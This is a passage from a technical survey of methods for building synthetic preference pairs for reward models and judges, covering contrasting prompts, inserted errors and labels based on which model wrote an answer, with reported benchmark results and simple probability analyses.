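Xu and colleagues replaced the good and bad remarks with numbers. They request the chosen response as "a top-notch response that merits a perfect score of 10 out of 10" and the rejected one as "a good response that merits a perfect score of" some lower number. This lets a developer set the size of the gap. They trained a policy in three rounds, raising the rejected score from 3 to 5 to 7 in their reported results, though their description of the method gives 9 for the last round.

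An independent reward model gave the answers higher scores on average as the number in the prompt rose. Raising the rejected score also seems to have helped. After three rounds, the policy scored 25.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, compared with 23.7% when the rejected score was fixed at 3. The two versions scored almost the same on MT-Bench (6.0 and 5.9). Xu and colleagues collected no human labels on the pairs and trained no judge.

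They also offer a proof that the answers differ in quality. Let $f(y)$ be the true quality of answer $y$, $r$ the requested score and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model's normal way of answering. They assume that a model asked for score $r$ writes answers with probability

$$\pi(y \mid r) \propto \exp\big(-\gamma\,|f(y) - r|^2\big)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $\gamma$ measures how closely the model's sense of a score follows true quality. The formula assumes most of what needs showing, but it does make clear what could go wrong. Suppose a model's normal answers average 7 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and its sense of scores is loose, with an error of 3 points. Asked for a 10, it writes answers that average 7.3. Asked for a 3, it averages 6.6. The requested gap of seven points becomes 0.7, and the label is right about 70% of the time. If the developer raises the rejected score to 7,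 this falls to about 59%. A number in the prompt controls the gap only as well as the model understands the scale.

The prompt's wording can also show up in the answer. When Xu and colleagues used the chosen prompt at test time, the model sometimes began with phrases like "Okay, here is a 10-score answer". They used pattern matching to remove such answers from the training pairs. A developer of judges would also have to remove them, since a judge could learn to rate answers by the phrase instead of their quality.

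### Checking the order with the model's own probabilities

Prompting a model for a good answer makes a better one more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In one pair from Liu and colleagues, the question was how to make someone cry. With the positive prompt, the model suggested telling the person that you never loved them, while with the negative prompt it suggested cutting onions.

Their method, DLMA (direct large model alignment), adds a check. After writing answer $a_1$ under the positive prompt and $a_2$ under the negative one, the model calculates how probable each text is under both prompts:

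$$R = \log\frac{\pi(a_1 \mid p_+)}{\pi(a_1 \mid p_-)} - \log\frac{\pi(a_2 \mid p_+)}{\pi(a_2 \mid p_-)}$$

The first term is large if $a_1$ is much more typical of the positive prompt than of the negative one, and the second is large if the same is true of $a_2$. A positive $R$ supports the intended order. The check caught the onion pair, which scored −6.0.

On the 1,000 human-labelled pairs, the sign of $R$ matched the human label 79.4% of the time for the 7B model, compared with 56.8% when the same model compared the answers directly. Larger scores were also more reliable. On questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, GPT-4 preferred the positive-prompt answer in 80% of the pairs with scores above 30, but in only 35% of those with scores between 0 and 10 (some of the others may have been ties).

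The check doesn't separate quality from other differences between the prompts. Because $a_1$ came from the positive prompt and $a_2$ from the negative one, $R$ is positive on average whatever the prompts are about. It measures how strongly each answer reflects its prompt, which matches quality only if the prompts differ in quality and nothing else. One negative prompt described the model as "able to generate any kind of content". A printed pair with a score of 29.9 has a rejected answer that includes the phrase "as an AI I am able to generate content". Repeating the prompt's wording would raise the score regardless of the advice in the rest of the answer.

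The check also fails on text the model did not write. On the original PKU-SafeRLHF answers, the 7B model's check agreed with people in 51.0% of pairs, about what chance would give. A developer therefore can't use it to clean pairs from another source.

Liu and colleagues trained a policy directly, with no judge, and used $R$ to set how far apart training should push the two answers. GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with the check in 30% of comparisons and the one trained without it in 17%, and the rest were ties. Contrasting prompts made a larger difference. When GPT-4 compared the first policy with one whose training answers all came from the same prompt, it preferred the first in 53% of comparisons and the other in 24%.

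### When the model refuses or overacts

Base LLaMA would play any role the prompt described. A safety-trained model may refuse to write a harmful answer, and the effect on the label depends on the question. If a user asks how to break into a neighbour's shed, the model will probably refuse under both prompts, and one refusal will be labelled better than the other at random. If the user asks how to remove a wine stain, the model will give advice under the positive prompt and may refuse under the negative one. That label is correct, but a judge trained on many such pairs would get many examples of refusals losing to helpful answers and few of a refusal winning for a good reason.

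One result in *PopAlign* fits this account, although it concerns a policy rather than a judge. Wang and colleagues used Yi-34B-Chat to write RLCD pairs and trained the smaller Yi-6B-Chat on them. They scored each policy by how often a GPT model preferred its answers to those of their own best policy. Training on the RLCD pairs raised the smaller model's helpfulness score from 36.0 to 47.2 but lowered its harmlessness score from 48.4 to 35.9.

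Liu and colleagues point out that the rejected answer only has to be relatively worse, so a model that is already safe can still produce usable pairs. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, the gains shrank with each round of training. The first round beat the starting model by 55% to 8%, the second beat the first by 33% to 23%, and the third beat the second by 21% to 18%.

A model that does follow the negative prompt may exaggerate the flaw. In one RLCD example, a user wants to make a false accusation, and the negative prompt produces a reply no ordinary assistant would give: "By all means, please do, even though there's absolutely no justification for the claim." In another, the user asks how to vandalise a mailbox. The 7B model's chosen answer gives joke instructions for doing it, while the rejected one misreads the question and explains email settings, so the rejected answer is, if anything, the less harmful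 of the two.

Milder requests may avoid both problems. Yang and colleagues suggest weaker prompts for larger models. A safety-trained model should also rarely refuse a request for "a good response" that would score 7 out of 10. Neither idea has been tested on judges.

### Helpful against harmless

Most of RLCD's harmlessness remarks named one quality, but several combined two, such as "(harmless, helpful response)" against "(harmful, unhelpful response)". Yang and colleagues also tried prompts about harmlessness alone. GPT-4 still preferred the resulting policy to the one trained on AI feedback, by 80.3% to 19.7%, but the policy often gave replies unrelated to the conversation, which is an easy way to be harmless.

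AI feedback had the same problem. When the examples in its scoring prompt dealt only with harmlessness, the 30B version trained a policy that told a user who had just flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta that it wasn't sure how to help.

Prompting for a chosen answer that is both helpful and harmless, and a rejected one that is neither, discourages empty replies but leaves out the hardest decisions. A judge will also have to compare pairs in which one answer gives a user the dangerous details they asked for and the other politely declines. A developer could generate such pairs by prompting for one "helpful but harmful" answer and one "harmless but unhelpful" answer, but would still have to decide which to label as better. That depends on the request and on how much risk the developer will accept.

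## Putting errors into a good answer

Error insertion needs only one written answer, whereas contrasting prompts produce two separate ones. A developer takes an answer that is probably good and changes only one thing, to introduce a known fault. The original becomes the chosen answer and the damaged copy the rejected one. Both have the same length, tone and layout, so a judge can't use those features to predict the label.

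### One wrong sum

Suppose the question is when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:35 and takes 2 hours and 50 minutes. A good answer reads: "Two hours after 14:35 is 16:35. Fifty minutes after that is 17:25. The train arrives at 17:25." Building the pair takes four steps:

1. Check the answer another way. Three hours after 14:35 is 17:35, and ten minutes before that is 17:25.
2. Choose a place for the fault, such as the second sum.
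3. Change 17:25 in that sentence to 17:15, as if someone had added forty minutes.
4. Copy the wrong time into the last sentence.

The last step is debatable because it changes a second sentence. Without it, the damaged copy would contradict itself and still end with the right time. A judge could reject the copy for the contradiction without adding anything up, and a reader who read only the last line would find no error. When the wrong time appears in both places, a judge has to do the sum to tell which copy is better.

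The label is right only if the original answer was right. For example, the original answer might say 17:15 when the correct time is 17:25. If the edit changes it to 17:25, it corrects the answer and the label is backwards. If the edit changes it to 17:05, the label ranks one wrong answer above another.

The edit also has to make the answer wrong. A model asked to introduce an error might write "5:25 pm", which only rephrases the answer. That pair would teach a judge to prefer one way of writing the time for no reason.

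### Corrupted sentences in summaries and translations

Error insertion is older than chat models. In 2019, up to 30% of the summaries that models wrote in their own words contradicted or went beyond the source article, and there was no large set of human labels for training a checker. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) made their own training data, starting with single sentences from news articles. These originals were always correct, because a sentence taken from an article agrees with it by definition.

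A program then put errors into the sentences by swapping a name or number for another, changing a pronoun, or adding or removing "not". In one example, a lien of $12.6 million became one of $3.45 million. To stop the classifier from treating every altered sentence as wrong, Kryściński and colleagues made harmless variants by translating sentences into another language and back. They also randomly repeated or dropped words in the training examples so that the classifier would not learn to treat clumsy text as a sign of an error.

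They chose these edits after studying the mistakes of real summarisation models, which mostly concerned names, numbers and pronouns. The resulting classifier, FactCC, reached 74.2% accuracy on 503 sentences that real models had written and the researchers had labelled by hand. This figure weights correct and incorrect sentences equally, so guessing scores 50%. The same base model scored 51.5% and 52.1% after training on two existing human-labelled sets for related tasks. In this case, training on inserted errors carried over to natural ones, although FactCC still misjudged about a quarter of the sentences.

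The edits suited the summarisation models of the time, which mostly paraphrased single sentences. FactCC failed on summaries that reworded the source heavily, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022). *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) attributes the limits of such classifiers to the difficulty of simulating every type of factual error.

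Xu, Tuan and colleagues (2022), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, added an estimate of how much each edit matters. They trained their metric, SEScore, on ordinary sentences into which a program had put up to five errors, without letting one error overwrite another. After each edit, a separate model estimated the probability that the old sentence implied the new one, and the probability that the new one implied the old. If both were at least 0.9, the error was minor and subtracted 1 point from the score. Otherwise, it was severe and subtracted 5. A sentence with two severe and two minor errors therefore scored −12.

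The lowest possible penalty is 1, so a sentence loses a point even if the program has replaced a word with a perfect synonym. SEScore worked well despite this flaw. Averaged over four sets of expert-rated translations, its rank correlation with the human scores was 0.195, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The best earlier metric trained without human ratings reached 0.154, and COMET, which was trained with them, reached 0.189.

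To train Google's translation metric *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) added a small number of synthetic bad translations to the human-rated data and gave each a fixed penalty from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). Gibberish got 25, a translation with a sentence or its ending removed got 5 to 25, and a reference translation without its final punctuation mark got 1. The researchers then tested whether the metric ranked the original above the damaged copy, and whether it ranked real translations as professional raters had.

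| Test | Correct without synthetic examples | Correct with them |
|---|---|---|
| Empty translation | 51.4% | 94.1% |
| Fluent but unrelated translation | 81.0% | 99.1% |
| Part of the text missing | 68.8% | 96.3% |
| Final punctuation missing | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| Human-rated, English to German | 61.2% | 61.8% |
| Human-rated, Chinese to English | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| Human-rated, English to Chinese | 57.4% | 57.7% |

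The metric learned to catch the inserted errors but became no better at ranking ordinary translations. Juraska and colleagues ran each setting only once, so differences of half a point could be chance. Ordinary translations rarely contain such severe errors, so the synthetic examples mainly help the metric catch the few that do.

The punctuation examples barely helped. Juraska and colleagues suspect that many of the reference translations were imperfect. A flawed reference with its full stop removed still got a penalty of only 1, so some poor translations had nearly perfect scores in the training data. A year later, in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the metric on Google's Gemma 3 model and reported that it significantly outperformed the 2024 version.

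### Damaged answers for reward models

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta made such pairs for questions about images. A text-only language model introduced "subtle but meaningful errors" into answers from Meta's fine-tuning data by changing an object, an attribute or a calculation. Meta treated the original answer as the better one and used the pairs to train both reward models and the policy itself.

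A model that can't see the image can still reliably introduce an error by contradicting a correct answer, for example by changing a car's colour from red to blue. Adding a detail is riskier, because a dog that the model invents might really be in the picture. Both methods need accurate fine-tuning answers. For its human-labelled pairs, Meta let annotators correct mistakes in the chosen answer because image questions leave little room for inaccuracy.

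*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) loosened the method. A label drawn in advance decides whether the second answer should be better or worse than the first. The model then writes the second answer using the first answer and a list of qualities such as relevance and completeness. For example, it might give a summary of a Reddit post worse coverage and accuracy. The original need not be good, because the model can also improve it and make the original the rejected answer. The edits can be large, so these pairs no longer isolate one fault.

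The table shows how often a small Google reward model, Gemini-Nano-1, picked the preferred answer on two test sets, after training on human-labelled pairs, constructed pairs or both. QA Feedback contains long answers to questions, and TLDR contains summaries of Reddit posts.

| Training pairs | QA Feedback | TLDR |
|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled only | 63.7% | 74.6% |
| RLCD only | 60.2% | 70.7% |
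| RMBoost only | 61.3% | 71.5% |
| Human-labelled and RLCD | 64.1% | 76.6% |
| Human-labelled and RMBoost | 68.0% | 77.3% |
| Same, without the named qualities | 63.7% | 75.8% |
| Same as full RMBoost, but damaging a trusted answer | 68.8% | 79.3% |

Adding constructed pairs to the human ones improved results here. Naming specific qualities mattered, since on QA Feedback a general request for a "good" or "bad" answer gave no gain over human data alone. The version closest to error insertion, which always damaged a trusted answer, did best on both of these sets, although the trusted answers also brought in extra information.

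RMBoost's lead over RLCD is less clear. Shen and colleagues compared the two with four reward models on three datasets. With constructed pairs alone, RMBoost won seven of the twelve comparisons, lost four and tied one. With human data mixed in, it won eleven, often by less than a point, and tied one. RMBoost also used about 30% more tokens, because the model has to read the first answer before writing the second.

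They checked the finished pairs with AI feedback and removed the doubtful ones. Skipping this step lowered performance by 0 to 1.2 points, so either most labels were already right or the check missed the incorrect ones.

Their analysis also describes what error insertion gives up in return for better labels. Let $x$ be the instruction, $y_1$ the first answer, $y_2$ the edited one, $l$ the label and $I$ the editing instruction. If the label is right, training on constructed pairs is equivalent to training on natural pairs in which each pair has the weight

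$$\beta = \frac{\Pr(y_2 \mid x, y_1, l, I)}{\Pr(y_2 \mid x)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the model writes $y_2$ when told to edit, and the denominator is the probability that it writes $y_2$ when answering normally. A weight of 1 means the edited answer is as common as it would be in normal use. Shen and colleagues found that the typical weight was closer to 1 for RMBoost than for RLCD. An answer that is fifty times as likely under the editing instruction counts fifty times, while a natural mistake that the instruction never produces doesn't count at all. AI feedback has the opposite weakness, since its answers are natural but its labels may be wrong.

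### Changing one quality at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that tries to change only one quality in each edit. Crome starts from existing preference pairs. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then makes the stronger answer worse on one of these qualities, or the weaker answer better on one. Each edited answer forms a new pair with its original.

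A language model can't change one quality in complete isolation. An edit that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer, and a reward model could learn to reward the length. Crome therefore adds pairs labelled as ties. In the main version, two answers appear under an unrelated question. If someone asked for a soup recipe, neither the 17:25 answer nor the 17:15 answer would help, so the two should get the same score. If the gap between their scores is $\Delta$, the loss for a tie is

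$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The loss is smallest, at about 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and it rises to about 1.55 when they differ by 3. It therefore penalizes the reward model for scoring the longer or tidier of two useless answers higher.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested edits that should not change the verdict. In one variant, a model paraphrased an answer. In another, it rewrote the weaker answer to match the stronger one's content while keeping the weaker one's style. Unlike inserted errors, these edits must not matter, or the label is wrong. A paraphrase can easily drop a fact by accident.

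A 9-billion-parameter model trained to compare two answers scored 81.2% on RewardBench with the original pairs alone, 82.5% with RRM, an earlier method of adding pairs, and 87.8% with Crome. Accuracy rose from 77.5% to 87.1% on safety and from 85.9% to 94.4% on reasoning, but ordinary chat, already at 97.9%, did not improve. With a reward model that scores one answer at a time, Crome reached 85.5% overall, against 83.5% for RRM, but scored lower on harder chat (65.8% against 69.2%).

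The comparing model also did better than its rivals on 21 of the 23 kinds of rewording in reWordBench, which changes the text of RewardBench pairs without changing their meaning. The tie pairs contributed to this, since every version with them beat the version with only the quality edits. Crome's results don't show what edited pairs would do alone, because they were always added to an existing training set. RewardBench's buggy-code pairs also resemble Crome's own, which may have raised Crome's reasoning score.

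Crome keeps only the added pairs that a simpler reward model got wrong or was unsure about. Like the filter for LLMBar, this may select mislabelled pairs along with hard ones.

### Bugs that people inserted and bugs that a model wrote

Inserted errors help a judge only if they resemble the errors it will encounter. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) compared inserted errors with naturally occurring ones in code while training CriticGPT at OpenAI. CriticGPT reads one answer and writes comments on its faults, and it learned from people who ranked such comments. Because it is not a judge, it provides indirect evidence about judges, but most of its training data contained inserted errors.

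Contractors added subtle bugs to Python code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code. They also checked that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

The researchers then tested critics on inserted bugs and on natural ones, which came from ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear problem. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch. However, the test set included only natural bugs that somebody had already noticed, so it left out the unnoticed ones, where a judge would be most useful.

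Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but preferred CriticGPT's only 63% of the time on natural bugs. Part of the drop may be because people do better on easier bugs. But McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs, and that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs.

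Even so, training on inserted bugs helped. In an automated evaluation with GPT-4, a critic trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that people ranked critiques less consistently when they had no known bug to look for. CriticGPT was also more thorough on natural bugs, and made fewer false claims, than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

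A harder experiment used pairs of solutions to programming contest problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. The model wrote the wrong solution itself, and the researchers had to sample many solutions to find pairs that were difficult for people. Comments from an early critic did not significantly help contractors pick the right solution. That critic wrote one critique per solution, and McAleese and colleagues did not study in depth whether more computing time would have helped.

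### Whether the practice carries over

The main argument for small edits is that the developer knows exactly why one answer is worse. The developer could also require the judgement to name the fault, since the editing program records where it is. This would check the judge's reasoning better than filtering by verdict. Kryściński and colleagues used the recorded locations to train a second classifier to mark the wrong words. Its accuracy, 72.9%, was slightly lower than the first's, but the marks helped people check summaries.

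Artificial errors may be too easy to spot, of the wrong type or in the wrong place. For example, one of FactCC's random swaps turned "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux", which looks wrong even without the article. Errors written by a language model are more fluent, but *SESCORE2* (2022), the successor to SEScore, warns that they bring in that model's biases and are less varied.

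An experiment suggests that where an error is inserted matters even when it is the right type of error. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) to solve multiplications and 4×4 Sudokus step by step. In a fifth of the training solutions, they inserted one to four wrong steps, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The models learned to produce those words and the correct step, but not the error itself.

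Wu and colleagues based the errors on mistakes that models had made. For each of 100 multiplication solutions with a natural error, their program generated 10,000 errors for the same step. These included the exact natural error in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

Wu and colleagues then cut solutions off just after the first error and let the trained model continue. In multiplication, Google's gemma-3 detected 83% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones. In Sudoku, where Wu and colleagues did not report the same check on the errors, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 detected 94% of inserted errors and 8% of natural ones. The best case was Qwen2.5 on multiplication, which detected 100% of inserted errors and 78% of natural ones but corrected only 40% of the natural ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on the context. A program can insert a carrying error at any addition,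 while a model makes carrying errors at the additions that are hard for it.

A judge may do better than this result suggests. The natural errors came from a model with the same starting point as the checker and almost the same training, so the checker probably tended to miss the same errors that the writer tended to make. A judge that a developer trains from its own policy, to score that policy's answers, might share most of the policy's weak spots, but a judge that scores another developer's model might not. FactCC's much better result fits this account, since it checked sentences that unrelated models had written.

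Wu and colleagues also asked language models to insert more realistic errors. The models often wrote that they were making a mistake, or made implausible errors. Current models may do better. McAleese and colleagues proposed training a model to insert subtle errors like those it normally makes.

Another option is to use a model's real mistakes as the rejected answers. Meta did something similar for Llama 3, generating several answers to each question, selecting some and rejecting the rest. Using real mistakes requires knowing which answers are wrong. As Wu and colleagues point out, the hard part is then building a fast and accurate checker, and a developer who had one could label pairs directly.

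## Ranking answers by the model and setup that produced them

A developer can give the same instruction to a strong model and a weak one and label the strong model's answer as better. This avoids damaging a good answer to create the worse one, because the weak model makes real mistakes without being asked to. The strong model's answers are better only on average, so some labels will be wrong.

### Five setups in a fixed order

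Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) built ALMoST on this idea in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*. Like RLCD, ALMoST used LLaMA, but it got assistant-like answers by putting example conversations in front of each question. It ranked the setups in advance by assuming that a larger model beats a smaller one, more examples beat fewer, and better examples beat worse ones. The first two assumptions came from a 2021 study by Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, who had found that people somewhat preferred larger models and longer prompts.

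The ordinary examples came from conversations that Askell and colleagues had written to show a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Kim and colleagues rewrote three of them to be longer, more faithful to the question and better laid out. In one, a user asks whether to salt pasta water, and the assistant gives four numbered reasons, then a full recipe when the user asks for one.

The table lists the five setups from best to worst according to the rule. The last column comes from a later check, in which GPT-4 compared each setup's answers to 80 test questions with those of Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, so the maximum is 160 wins.

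| Rank | Model size | Examples in the prompt | Wins against Alpaca-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 billion parameters | 3 rewritten | 77 |
| 2 | 30 billion | 5 ordinary | 39 |
| 3 | 13 billion | 3 ordinary | 17 |
| 4 | 7 billion | 3 ordinary | 12 |
| 5 | 7 billion | 1 ordinary | 12 |

Five ranked answers make ten pairs. In each pair, the answer from the higher-ranked setup becomes the chosen one.

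### The check that upset the rule

Kim and colleagues also tested setups they had not used to make the pairs. The 7B model with three short, rewritten example conversations won 52 times and the 30B model with the ordinary examples won 39, so the quality of the examples mattered more here than a fourfold difference in model size.

The gap between 52 and 39 is small enough that chance could explain it, especially since the 160 verdicts cover only 80 questions. The comparison with the 13B model is clearer. It had as many examples as the 7B model, but ordinary ones, and won 17 times. GPT-4 was the only judge, and language models tend to favour longer answers, which the rewritten examples encourage. Some of the prompt's advantage may therefore come from length.

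Larger models did give better answers when the prompt stayed the same. With the rewritten examples, the 7B, 13B and 30B models won 52, 59 and 77 times. The five training setups were also still ranked correctly despite the unexpected result, because only the largest model had used the better prompt. If Kim and colleagues had given that prompt to the 7B model and labelled its answers by model size, many of their labels would have marked the worse answer as better.

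At the bottom of the ranking, the 7B model won 12 times with three examples and 12 times with one, so a label that prefers its three-example answer to its one-example answer is probably little better than chance.

### Two filters

Kim and colleagues found that the rule often failed on individual pairs and that these errors made reward model training unstable, so they added two filters.

The first, the heuristic filter, discards answers that contain or begin with phrases such as "I don't know" or "well". In one example, when asked about the most widely spoken language in South America, the 30B model offers to search the web and report back. The ranking rule places this above the 13B model's plain statement that it is Spanish.

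The heuristic filter also checks length, because a very short answer from a good setup often means generation failed. Let $M$ and $S$ be the mean and standard deviation of the five answers' lengths in characters. A pair stays if the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one, or longer than $M - S/2$. For example, when a user asked what the model could say about the moon, the 13B model replied "What would you like to know?" and the 7B model gave a relevant fact. The rule ranks the first reply higher, but that reply is shorter than the other and far below the threshold, so the filter drops the pair. The second condition keeps some pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter, because without them the reward model could learn simply to prefer longer answers.

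The filter doesn't check whether a long answer is true. On the question about South America, the top-ranked setup wrote the longest reply, which put the number of Spanish speakers on the continent at 410 million, added 17.7 million Brazilians and gave a total of 537 million. The sum is wrong, but the rule still ranks this reply above four shorter ones.

For the second filter, Kim and colleagues trained a separate reward model on questions and answers from StackExchange, a group of websites where users vote on each other's answers. They kept a pair only if this model agreed with the label. ALMoST's training data is therefore not purely constructed, because the votes bring in human preferences.

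They started with about 10,000 instructions and ended with 13,687 pairs. If they formed all ten pairs for every instruction, the two filters together removed about 86% of the pairs.

### How well the reward model did

Kim and colleagues tested their reward model on human-labelled pairs from the part of HH-RLHF that deals with helpfulness.

| Method | Share of human choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Always pick the longer answer | 59.4% |
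| Reward model, StackExchange pairs only | 63.7% |
| Reward model, constructed pairs with both filters | 65.2% |
| Same, without the StackExchange filter | 63.3% |
| Same, without the heuristic filter | 55.5% |
| Reward model, 11,738 human-labelled pairs (single-turn) | 65.2% |
| Reward model, all 43,835 human-labelled pairs | 71.8% |

Without the heuristic filter, ALMoST's reward model did worse than a program that counts characters. The raw ranking was therefore poor training data, and much of ALMoST's accuracy came from the filter's few simple rules for recognizing failed answers.

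With both filters, training on the constructed pairs worked as well as training on a similar number of human-labelled pairs, even though the human-labelled pairs had the advantage of coming from the same collection as the test. But the StackExchange model, which served only as a filter, scored 63.7% on its own, just 1.5 points below the final reward model.

On a small benchmark of 221 comparisons about helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, the ALMoST reward model picked the better answer 76.0% of the time. It was weakest on harmlessness, at 67.2%. The ranking rule has no criterion for harm, although the example conversations show a careful assistant.

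Kim and colleagues then used the reward model to train a 7B policy. Human raters preferred its answers to Alpaca's in 55.0% of comparisons, though agreement among raters was only moderate (Fleiss' kappa 0.41). This result is indirect evidence about the reward model, because the policy also learned from answers that the 30B model wrote with the better prompt.

### How large the gap must be

A short calculation shows how often a label based on the source of an answer should be right. Suppose the quality of each model's answers varies around its own average with standard deviation $s$, in the shape of a normal distribution, and the averages differ by $d$. If the two answers vary independently, the difference in their quality has mean $d$ and variance $s^2 + s^2$, so its standard deviation is $s\sqrt{2}$. The label is right whenever the difference is above zero, which happens with probability

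$$P(\text{label is right}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Yang and colleagues applied the same formula to contrasting prompts, with the effect of the prompt in place of the capability gap.

| Gap between the averages | Label is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 $s$ | 64% |
| 1 $s$ | 76% |
| 2 $s$ | 92% |
| 3 $s$ | 98% |

Even a gap of one standard deviation between two setups leaves almost a quarter of the labels wrong. In a ranking of five setups spaced half a standard deviation apart, labels would be right 64% of the time for neighbouring setups and 92% of the time for the top and bottom setups. The average over all ten pairs of setups would be about 75%, and dropping the four neighbouring pairs would raise it to about 82%.

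The formula assumes that the gap is the same for every instruction, which is optimistic. Suppose half the instructions are so easy that both models do equally well, and on the other half the gap is two standard deviations. The average gap is still one standard deviation, but the label is right only 71% of the time, and the easy instructions account for most of the errors. A small model that sometimes breaks down completely also has a wider spread in quality than a large one, and for a given average gap, a wider spread makes the label less reliable.

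A huge gap between the models or setups would remove almost all the wrong labels, but the answers would be easy to tell apart, as they are when an instruction is changed too much.

### Two weak models and a stronger student

ALMoST's researchers made their best setup as good as they could. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* whether the better answer in a pair needs to be good. They hypothesized that a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality between two answers (the "delta"), even if it already writes better answers than either of them. They trained policies, not judges, so their results are only indirect evidence about judges.

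One toy experiment measured quality by the number of sections with bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 sections per answer. Fine-tuning it to imitate answers with three sections lowered this to 4.4. But when it was trained with DPO to prefer three sections to two, it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. With the preference reversed, it wrote 1.1. With three sections on both sides, it wrote 6.1, close to the original 5.9. The model learned from the pairs whether to write more or fewer sections, and went far beyond the examples.

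The next experiment tested ordinary answer quality. An 8B Llama model wrote the chosen answers to 50,000 prompts, and a 3B model from the same family wrote the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the 8B model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, even though every chosen answer was its own. With the labels reversed, the average fell to 63.2. Both changes are small but in the expected directions.

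The main experiment used Tülu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. The original recipe collects answers from many strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and has GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8B starting model but replaced the answers and the labels. The 3B version of Qwen 2.5 wrote every chosen answer and the 1.5B version wrote every rejected one, so the answers didn't need to be scored.

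| Preference pairs for the 8B policy | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap sets, made up of Qwen pairs, matched the original, although GPT-4o rated its chosen answers 3.98 out of 5 on average, against 4.44 for the original's. The Qwen pairs also matched the standard data for another open model, OLMo 2 7B (55.0 against 54.8).

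Geng and colleagues checked the labels by having GPT-4o score the answers in their best set, and its scores agreed with model size on 80.5% of the pairs. If GPT-4o were always right, the formula above would put the gap at about 1.2 standard deviations, but GPT-4o makes mistakes and its preferences differ from people's. Policies trained on the two kinds of label did about equally well, averaging 63.4 with model size and 62.9 with GPT-4o. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote longer answers, by about 200 characters on one benchmark, probably because GPT-4o favours length. Labels based on model size can't pick up that bias from a scorer.

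The researchers read the pairs and found no single quality that always separated the two models' answers. On mathematics and code, the 3B model was sometimes right where the 1.5B model was wrong. On factual questions, it sometimes gave more detail. On questions with a brief answer, it sometimes wrote out its reasoning while the smaller model gave only the result. Training on such pairs would expose a judge to several kinds of difference, but the preferred answer would always come from the same model, so the judge might learn to recognise that model's style.

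### When the gap stops helping

Geng and colleagues tested how the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers affects training. They paired seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in all 21 combinations and trained the 8B policy on each set. Results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The chosen answers also had to be roughly as good as the policy's own, but making them better than that added little.

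Training on 72B answers chosen over 32B or 14B answers made the policy worse than it had been at the start. In both cases, DPO lowered the probability of the chosen answers as well as the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy was unlearning good behaviour, because both answers in a pair were much stronger than its own. This explanation would not apply to a judge, which doesn't write answers. But a small gap would still produce noisy labels, and a judge might learn little from them.

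The low quality of the answers could matter more for judges than it did for the policy. A policy can move in the direction of the difference between the two models' answers and surpass both models, but a judge has to compare the answers it receives, and answers from a 1.5B and a 3B model look unlike those of a strong policy. The policy experiments do not test whether a judge trained on weak pairs can rank strong answers.

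### Why two weak teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of their hypothesis for a very simple model. Each classifier sorts random points into two classes and is represented by a direction in space. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the correct one, $\theta^*$. The vectors $u$ and $v$ have length one and point in the directions of the stronger and weaker teachers. Training the student to prefer the stronger teacher's labels to the weaker teacher's moves it, on average, along $u - v$.

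A teacher that is right 70% of the time has a cosine of 0.59 with the correct direction $\theta^*$, and one that is right 60% of the time has a cosine of 0.31. Subtracting the weaker teacher from the stronger one leaves 0.28, so the difference points partly towards $\theta^*$, even if the student is already right 80% of the time. Errors that the two teachers share cancel out.

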